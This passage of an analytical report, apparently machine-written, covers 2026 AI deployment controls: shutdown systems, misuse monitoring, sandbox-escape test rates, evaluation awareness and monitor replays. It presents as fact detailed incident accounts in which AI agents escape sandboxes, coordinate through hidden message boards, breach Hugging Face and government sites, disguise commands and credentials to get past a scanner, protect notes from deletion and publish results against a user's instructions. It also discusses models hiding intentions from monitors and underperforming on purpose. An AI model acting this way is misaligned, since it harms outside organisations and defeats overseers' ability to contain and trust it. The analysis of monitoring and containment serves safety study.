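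When somebody orders a stop, Control Room cancels the job's permission and blocks its later requests for model output. The stop does not depend on the researcher's own code, which matters because researchers change that code often. The 35-second delay occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

CIOL points out that after a job is stopped, its underlying process may keep running without access to the model. A program the agent had already started might therefore continue without further input from the agent, and the sandbox would still have to contain it.

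If OpenAI's Control Room fails, the system denies all requests until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported in November that this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI would soon extend it to the rest. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. The monitor for models in training can order a stop without waiting for a person. This saves time but would halt many harmless jobs if most of the monitor's alerts were false.

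The 35-second figure would not apply to the security firm's job. OpenAI serves customers through more centralised infrastructure, with its own systems for taking a model out of service. Withdrawing a model could be a much less targeted response, since one bad job might lead to thousands of customers being interrupted.

In July, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This works well when the agent has exceeded its instructions, but it doesn't help when the user gave it harmful instructions, so the developer needs another way to detect misuse.

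### What happens to the records

The transcript of a security firm's finished job can still reveal a plan that spans several jobs. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for this reason in June 2026. It previously allowed some business customers zero data retention, under which its systems analysed prompts and answers and then discarded them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), the company argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads across tasks, sessions and accounts. For instance, a thief with a stolen access key may send requests that each look ordinary, and the operator can detect the theft only by noticing a change in the account's usual behaviour.

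The privacy risks are considerable. The security firm's prompts may contain its client's source code and descriptions of unpatched flaws. A month of such prompts from many firms would be very valuable to a thief. Law firms and banks send other kinds of confidential material, and rules often limit who may see it. Some regulated companies accepted Anthropic's reasons but still could not use the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive data.

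Anthropic had warned that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI still offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing.

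Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. The customer still keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Automated software scans the stored data for signs of misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the software looks for patterns across requests, including signs of agents exceeding their users' intentions. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

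When the software finds a possible threat, it sends the customer an alert. Anthropic calls this alert a "Safety Case", although it is not an argument that anything is safe. The alert lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic learns that there was an alert but cannot see the conversation that triggered it.

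The arrangement should work well against a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer has a strong incentive to investigate. It is much weaker if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A dishonest firm could report that its suspicious transcripts were authorised tests, and Anthropic could not check the claim because it would not have the transcripts. Anthropic could still withdraw access from a firm whose alerts kept recurring without a good explanation, but the original vetting matters even more under this system.

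Time also limits monitoring. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the thirty-day period its software examines together, and a patient attacker could spread a plan over a longer time. Slow harm from well-meant requests is usually even harder to find, because a complete archive of them might contain nothing the software is looking for.

Smaller customers have less choice. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported that the June rule, under which Anthropic holds the data, would still apply to non-enterprise users of these models.

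### Limits on time and volume

The layers described so far check requests, jobs and patterns of use for problems. Operators could also limit how long customers use a system and how much work they accept from it. These limits are better suited to harm that builds slowly, but most are still proposals.

If approvals expired, the developer would have to repeat its checks after, say, six months or a change of model. Expiry would also close forgotten accounts whose keys somebody might steal. On its product page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gives no expiry date and invites security teams to apply for access to "future models" as well as current ones. Unless Anthropic repeats the check, an approval for today's model could carry over to a stronger one. With a six-month limit, a developer with 200 customers would have to do 400 reviews a year. At renewal, the developer could also ask for evidence that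 was unavailable the first time, such as how many flaws the customer has found in the model's work.

Operators have adopted some usage caps, but most limit the number of users, as Anthropic's do for its top two tiers, and one user may be able to run many agents. Anthropic's product page lists no limit on output. It also advertises a faster version of Mythos at twice the normal price, so a customer can pay to produce unchecked work more quickly.

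A cap based on how much work the customer can check would be more useful. In the earlier calculation, a cap of 10,000 pieces a month would have kept the long-run number of hidden flaws at 40 instead of 160, if reviewers kept catching 90 per cent of flaws. A cap on the rate of work would also limit how much an agent could do in the hour and a half before a stop took effect. Customers would resist such a cap if competitors had none, and developers would lose sales.

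Sampled audits would send a random selection of accepted work to independent reviewers. OpenAI's closest existing practice is to have an AI reviewer check a 5 per cent sample of unflagged activity for misbehaviour. That check would probably miss an honest mistake in a patch, so an audit of quality would have to examine the patch itself.

Such an audit needs a large sample if hidden flaws are rare. In the earlier starting case, two flaws escaped routine checks in every 10,000 pieces of work. Even perfect auditors would have to examine about 15,000 pieces to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which is more than the customer accepts in a month. Planting known flaws takes less work. If the customer planted 200 now and another 200 next year, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in its reviewers' success rate from 90 to 80 per cent. Before anybody used the code,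 the customer would have to remove the planted flaws that reviewers missed. A small random audit would still be worthwhile because it could find kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

Planned periods without the system are also only a proposal. A customer could have one team at a time work without the model for a week each quarter. That would show whether its engineers could still check the model's work, and whether the organisation could keep operating if the developer withdrew access. Customers of Mythos 5 had an unplanned version of this test when export controls interrupted the service. A hospital or bank should not switch off a defensive tool everywhere at once, particularly on a schedule that attackers could learn.

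The table includes both adopted and proposed layers. The last four rows are the proposals.

| Layer | Escape | Misuse | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and stated purpose | None | Applicants with a bad record or an implausible purpose | None |
| Safety classifiers | Few signs, if they inspect only requests | A dangerous request that is recognisable by itself | None |
| Sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters | Attempts to cross a barrier, if logs record them | Attempts to reach forbidden targets | None |
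| Activation probes and reviewer models | Suspicious reasoning or use of tools | Harmful work in the recent transcript | Repeated misbehaviour, if the reviewer recognises it |
| Automated investigators | A sequence of steps across a whole job | A harmful plan within one job | Little beyond the job under investigation |
| Monitoring across requests, with retained data | Agents that exceed their instructions in several sessions | Stolen keys and plans divided between sessions | Little, because the scans look for signs of serious misuse |
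| Human responders and shutdown | Confirm an alert and stop the job | Confirm an alert and stop the job | Usually no alert to act on |
| Expiring approvals | None directly | Dormant accounts and changes of purpose | Rising flaw counts, if renewal requires the data |
| Caps on output | Unusually heavy activity | Unusually heavy activity | Work growing faster than the customer can check it |
| Sampled audits and planted flaws | None | Harmful code in accepted work | Hidden flaws and weakening review |
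| Planned periods without the system | None | None | Lost skills and dependence |

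## Tests of isolation and monitoring

An operator can test a sandbox or a monitor before customers depend on it. In some tests, researchers give a model the chance to cross a boundary and count how often it does. In others, they feed recorded or staged misbehaviour to a monitor and check whether it raises an alert. Developers have done most of this testing on their own systems.

### A sandbox with gaps

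Help Net Security reported results for five Claude models in Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, which has at least 1,800 scenarios. A model usually had to fail the task to respect the boundary.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used resources outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If each model attempted 1,800 scenarios once, Mythos 5 crossed the boundary in about 700 (39 per cent) and Mythos 5.2 in about 56 (3 per cent). This drop is much too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 would differ by only about four scenarios, which is too few to rank them.

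The rates measure how readily a model crosses a weak boundary, not whether it can break a strong one. This tendency matters to a commercial operator because real sandboxes have unintended gaps.

A model could also get a low score by failing to notice the gaps. That seems unlikely for Mythos 5.2, which rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published software flaws in another of Anthropic's tests.

A rate of 3.1 per cent per scenario may still be high for a long job. An agent that came across 20 such gaps, with an independent 3.1 per cent chance of using each, would use at least one 47 per cent of the time. Independence is a rough assumption, because a model may consistently respect one kind of boundary and ignore another.

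It would also help if developers said in advance what rate they would consider too high. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asking what result would have triggered the next risk threshold. A fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether 3.1 per cent is low enough to sell the model for a particular use.

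### Strong boundaries and ordinary work

*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI tested the containment it uses for training by having its strongest models attack it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added monitoring for attempts by agents to collaborate.

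The agents were instructed to look for a way out, so their success is not evidence that they would have tried without being asked. It does show that a model with a reason to escape might have succeeded, at least before the repairs. OpenAI now repeats these attacks continuously and concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The incident involved both willingness and ability to breach the sandbox. Anthropic rated it as low severity.

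Mythos 5.1 crossed the boundary in 21 per cent of the weakened-sandbox scenarios, but the same document gives a much lower rate for work inside the company. Anthropic's monitors caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses).

These results are compatible because most responses in ordinary work involve neither a gap nor a reason to use one, whereas Anthropic built the scenarios to provide both. The lower rate also includes only the cases the monitors caught. Even if it is accurate, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean 10,000 cases per 100 million responses. An operator would need to know how often a customer's work gives a model an opportunity and a reason to cross a boundary before using either figure to predict what will happen at that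 customer's site.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results are a poorer guide to real use if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicion, and Anthropic also looked for signs of suspicion that its models did not voice. In its automated behavioural audits, an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

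cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear. The more important complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size.

A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios. It crosses the boundary at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Then

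test result = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

In real use, the model would presumably have less reason for suspicion, so its rate should be closer to b. The test alone cannot determine b, because very different values of b fit the 3.1 per cent result.

| Share of scenarios with suspicion (s) | Crossing rate with suspicion (a) | Crossing rate without suspicion (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0% | 5.4% |
| 85% | 0% | about 21% |
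| 43% | 7.2% | 0% |

The 43 per cent figure comes from the behavioural audits, and the rate of suspicion in the sandbox scenarios may have been higher or lower. If it was about the same, suspicion could have hidden only a modest amount of misbehaviour. To hide a true rate as high as Mythos 5.1's score, suspicion would have had to prevent every crossing in about 85 per cent of scenarios.

The awareness scores are another reason to doubt that suspicion explains most of the improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same scores, but Mythos 5.1 crossed the boundary about six times as often.

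The table includes the last row because a model could treat a test as a puzzle whose intended solution is to escape. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about the test's purpose helped to explain the difference. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so Anthropic's rates are probably more useful for comparing models than for forecasting how often one will cross a boundary in production.

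Comparing models becomes harder over time. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A developer that keeps its old scenarios can compare models on identical tasks, but newer models may be more likely to recognise those scenarios as tests. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic expects the problem to grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

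Deliberate concealment would be worse. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often notice audits and can then hide their misalignment, developers should not expect audits to catch even a thoroughly misaligned model. It suggests measuring the skills that concealment would require and using the results to decide how far to trust an audit.

In Anthropic's tests of this kind, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models at controlling its written reasoning and completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. Denar reports stronger concealment by Mythos 5.2 in several tests, particularly when monitors could not see the model's reasoning. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 still performs poorly enough on new tests of covert action to support relying on detection in high-stakes situations. However,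 a model that was hiding its intentions might also do badly on these tests on purpose.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, carried out 122 runs in July 2026 with internet access on and safety classifiers off. Switching the classifiers off shows what the model itself will do, though customers would normally receive it with some safeguards in place.

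Live internet access removes one sign that a test is artificial, but it also lets a failed test harm real systems. Developers can take that risk unintentionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models reached other organisations' systems during four evaluations that were supposed to be offline.

The institute's 122 runs were likely to miss rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in one run in 100 has about a 71 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 122 runs, but one that occurs in one run in 1,000 has only about an 11 per cent chance. A service with thousands of jobs a day would encounter the rarer behaviour regularly.

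The institute's September test took place entirely in simulation, again with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

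Unlike Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, this one counted completed attacks, so its results reflect both willingness and ability. Astra may have been more willing than Sol to exceed its assignment, or it may have succeeded more often when it tried. For example, if both models had started such an attack in a third of runs, and Astra had finished seven in eight of its attacks and Sol fewer than one in five, the institute's results would have been the same. The number of attempts would therefore be as useful to an operator as the number of completed attacks, because it would help the operator decide whether to invest in changing the model's behaviour or in strengthening the barriers around it.

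The simulation protected real targets, but Astra may have detected that it was a simulation. If so, the 29.2 per cent could be too low, because the model behaved more cautiously, or too high, because it treated an attack as part of the exercise. Even so, completing an attack in nearly three of every ten runs is a poor result for a model that an operator intends to connect to live systems, and a strong reason not to sell it with the classifiers off.

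### Replaying a known incident

In OpenAI's best-known test of its monitoring, the company ran its newer monitors on recorded activity from July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In July, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after first leaving the sandbox. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene well before the agents reached any outside service.

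This is good evidence that the monitors can detect that kind of behaviour. But OpenAI had expanded the system because of the same incident, and a monitor ought to catch a case its designers have been studying. They may have adjusted it, deliberately or not, to features that the next incident will lack. For instance, the July agents left plenty of evidence by coordinating with one another, and an agent working alone might leave much less.

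The replay also did not measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every half-hour regardless of what happened would have passed. To judge the result, an operator would need to know how often the same monitor, at the same settings, raises alerts during harmless work.

Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. It also reports that OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the July evaluations. The original failure was therefore one of coverage, since even a perfect monitor would miss an incident if it was not running. OpenAI had already claimed in August that its production safeguards would have detected the behaviour, but this offers little reassurance if the dangerous work happens outside production.

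A search of old records can have the same weakness. Anthropic first looked for incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. An automated search had missed another set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful but limited check on the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

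A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen. Outsiders could stage them after the designers had fixed the settings, and mix them with ordinary work so that the test also measured false alarms. It would need many cases, because a monitor that catches only 74 per cent of incidents still has about a one in 20 chance of catching ten out of ten. Besides replaying recorded incidents, OpenAI tests its system on simulated attacks and audits current internal traffic.

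The escape that OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes in September is stronger evidence than the replay because it was live and unstaged. It is still only one case, and an escape that the monitors missed might never appear in the company's account. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside researchers tested the monitoring for three weeks and found new weaknesses in the version that existed on or before 21 July.

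### How long the tests lasted

None of these tests followed a commercial deployment for months. Anthropic's sandbox rates are per scenario and the UK institute's September rates are per run, so neither converts to a monthly rate. The replay covered a little over 30 hours between the first escape and the breach. The outside researchers' three weeks were the length of their investigation, not the time they watched any one group of agents. OpenAI's attacks on its own containment are continuous, but they target research systems that engineers keep changing.

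Short tests cover less use than they seem to. Suppose a developer tests an agent in 1,000 separate one-hour runs and sees no escape. With 95 per cent confidence, the true escape rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent an hour. A customer running 100 agents around the clock uses 1,000 agent-hours in ten hours and 72,000 in a 30-day month. At 0.3 per cent an hour, about 216 escapes would occur in that month.

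The developer would need about 216,000 agent-hours without an escape to show, with the same confidence, that the customer should expect no more than one escape a month. That is three months of the customer's use, and large changes to the model or the sandbox during that time would weaken the result.

Even 216,000 separate one-hour runs would not be equivalent to those three months, because each run starts with a clean environment, while a working deployment collects files, logins and exceptions to its rules. Staff also get used to approving what the agent does. Testing for these effects requires a deployment that runs long enough for them to develop.

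The operator could collect the hours from live use, but any hour in which its monitors missed an escape would count as clean. The operator would therefore have to stage harmless test incidents at random times throughout the three months, without warning the people who answer the alerts.

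## Incidents in which AI agents left their assigned environments

In 2026, AI agents from several developers reached systems outside their assigned environments without authorisation. Real incidents like these can show how long an organisation takes to notice an unexpected escape. The published accounts can establish that such incidents happen and how particular ones unfolded, but not how common they are.

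### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Two were involved in the breach, mainly a research model that the company never meant to release, but also GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran without the safeguards in customers' versions because the company wanted to measure their full ability. They had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible.

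The problem had begun two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent left a note in an internal service that supplied all the agents with software packages, asking the others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

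OpenAI had two more chances to act. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and repaired it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

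By the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. On 11 July they entered the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a timeline by the blogger Dubach.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told the police, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents had gained control of a research cluster. Investigators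 connected the two incidents on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had regained internet access and 55 days after they had first obtained it in training.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had used a shortcut to work out the answers, which were secret strings. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject a string obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face largely for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway.

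METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The team's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training, so the report's account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. The team also relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

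In about 7 per cent of those transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. The difference matters because transcripts are the main evidence in most of these cases.

On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family. Six days later they found and shut down another version. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

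### Breaches found by looking back

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had believed these evaluations were offline, but they had internet access, so even a model with no skill at escaping could have left them. The company found these cases, and later a fourth, by searching old transcripts.

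In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the public learned of it about three months later. Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had disrupted an Australian government website. OpenAI also confirmed that models in training and evaluation had accessed information from American government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

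Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since July. In some, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users, 53 in all. OpenAI had said in its August report that the Hugging Face breach did not affect customer data. That may well be true of that breach, but a customer who read the report in August would have been too reassured about the agents' behaviour as a whole.

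Other developers have had similar problems. eWeek reports that a Meta model reached real organisations during evaluations, and Doan lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models have caused breaches.

The UK AI Security Institute's July tests produced a less clear-cut case. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet while looking for a way into a simulated target. The agents had no explicit instructions about what internet use was allowed, which the institute considers a possible cause. If such cases are counted as escapes, the count partly depends on how well people write instructions.

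### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI's next reported escape came after the company had strengthened its isolation in August. An agent in training had to identify who had written a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent began testing its network access after its searches failed. It reached a public chatbot and sent at least 20 messages, including one asking for the capital of France, but never identified the writer.

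The safety case for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach it, but OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, as the safety case had assumed. When the automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether to stop the run, which helps to explain the delay of two and a half hours.

Training already penalised this kind of behaviour, and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI has decided not to resume training that model.

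OpenAI also paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports an 11-day pause, which matches the interval between the incident on 20 September and the restart on 1 October. The pause on other work may have been shorter, because OpenAI stopped the affected run before deciding on the rest.

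Exame notes that the changes made during the pause affect research environments, which are separate from those that customers use. The July breach did not interrupt OpenAI's products either. The company has shown that it will give up expensive research time after an escape, but these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would switch off a product that customers were paying for.

### Acceptable steps and an unacceptable result

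OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case most relevant to slow harm, which happened during ordinary work inside the company. It involved a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff used the model under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying.

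In one job, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them, although they were private. A security scanner detected a login credential in its first attempt and blocked it, so the model disguised the credential. Nobody would have approved the result, though each step could look acceptable on its own. The model wrote, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner, so anyone who read the whole record would have understood what it was doing.

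This resembles slow harm because a check on single actions could miss it. But here one model was pursuing one aim in one session, so a monitor that follows the session can assess where the steps are leading. When 200 customers accept slightly flawed work, there is no single sequence for a monitor to follow, and nobody is aiming at the outcome.

In another job, a model's unauthorised output spread to other people's work. The model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, but the contest rules required entrants to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a gap in its sandbox and posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from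 Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The method was good and probably did no harm. If it had contained a subtle flaw, OpenAI would have had no way to remove the flaw from other people's work, even after closing the sandbox.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sessions. It also found that its models retained instructions less well as a session grew longer, and trained this model to retain them better. This is direct but modest evidence that a limit set at the start of a job can weaken with time alone.

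When OpenAI replayed some of the old jobs, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only actions the company judged minor. In one missed case, the model explored machines it had no good reason to enter. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Missing only minor actions is a good result for detecting escapes, but a monitor with this record could still let slow harm build up, because such harm consists of minor actions.

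### What the cases can support

| Case | Setting | What failed | Who noticed, and when | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Limited internal use | Sandbox and approval checks | OpenAI, during monitored use | Unapproved publication; attempt to take private solutions | Access paused, then partly restored |
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation with safeguards off | Network isolation and separation of agents | Hugging Face within about two days; OpenAI after more than a week | Code run on 41 servers; private code and data copied | Research model withdrawn; two-week training pause |
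| Anthropic, from April | Misconfigured evaluations | Missing network isolation | Anthropic, in old transcripts; disclosed in late July | Three organisations breached; malicious package on 15 systems | Wider search of old transcripts |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Testing | Limits on online activity | OpenAI disclosed it about three months later | Government website disrupted | Disclosure and a review of past activity |
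| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | Network filtering and automatic stop | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes | At least 20 messages to an outside chatbot | Run stopped by hand; wider pause until 1 October |

None of these cases involved a vetted customer, so they cannot provide a failure rate for restricted commercial use. The July agents also worked under conditions that made such incidents more likely. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the test used the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products.

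If each of the 700 attackers had decided independently, a hundredfold fall would have reduced their number to seven. But one agent set up the main message board and hundreds followed, so the same fall might have prevented the attack or left the one agent needed to start it. For the same reason, it is unclear whether to count the July attack as one escape or 700 when calculating a failure rate.

The breach is relevant outside the laboratory because the top tiers of vetted access share some of its conditions. Customers in those tiers also give models long hacking tasks with few classifiers to block them, and often with a live network. Some of these tasks may also be impossible, since a penetration test of a well-secured system may have no solution. Customers do have the advantage of receiving finished models, whereas OpenAI notes that models in development may not have completed their safety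 training.

The cases are strong evidence that operators misjudge how well they have isolated their systems. Anthropic thought its evaluations were offline, but they were not. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Its September safety case contained the same kind of mistake, after a month of work on the problem. An operator's assurance that a system has no internet access should therefore count for little until someone has tried hard to disprove it.

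People were as much of a problem as the barriers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on, some of which had already reached its staff. By September, detection took minutes instead of days, but it was still unclear who or what should stop the run. A commercial operator could face the same uncertainty with a customer waiting for the result.

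### What goes unreported

Public reports include only incidents that someone found and chose to disclose, or that outsiders exposed. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the site's administrator was already deleting pages in June, and that an agent took steps to protect its notes from deletion.

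The public learned of the episode in September from researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, who had rebuilt the deleted pages. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. The company then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CTech reports that OpenAI defended itself by saying no established standard governs what developers should disclose. This is a fair description of the problem, but a company can tell a website's owner that its agents have been filling the site with notes without such a standard.

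There have also been more incidents than the published cases suggest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that companies in which agents found vulnerabilities will decide whether to disclose them. Some may prefer not to, or may have good reasons to wait, such as an unfinished repair. Kahn also reports an unresolved case in which the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

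Counts of incidents are therefore a poor way to compare developers. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and a company that searches millions of records will find more incidents than a company that does not. Punishing the companies that report the most incidents would discourage searching. Investigators face a related pressure. METR admits that its staff knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

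Even published accounts of incidents may lack details an operator needs. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* lists details missing from OpenAI's account of another case, including which model was involved, its stage of development, and whether any safeguards could have blocked the incident. After the July breach, METR called for independent investigations that would establish such facts and trace the behaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

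The public record of incidents is most biased against slow harm. An escape has a date, a log and usually a victim who can complain, as Hugging Face did. An engineer who approves 50 patches without reading them sets off no alert, and if one of the patches fails two years later, the report will probably describe an ordinary software fault. If 100 escapes and 100 equally serious cases of slow harm occurred in a year, and the public learned of half the escapes but only one case of slow harm, the record would contain 50 escapes and one case of slow harm. Better rules for reporting incidents would not correct this, because slow harm may never produce an event to report. Operators would have to publish regular measurements instead, such as the share of planted flaws that their customers' reviewers still catch.

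## What became of access restrictions on commercial models in 2026

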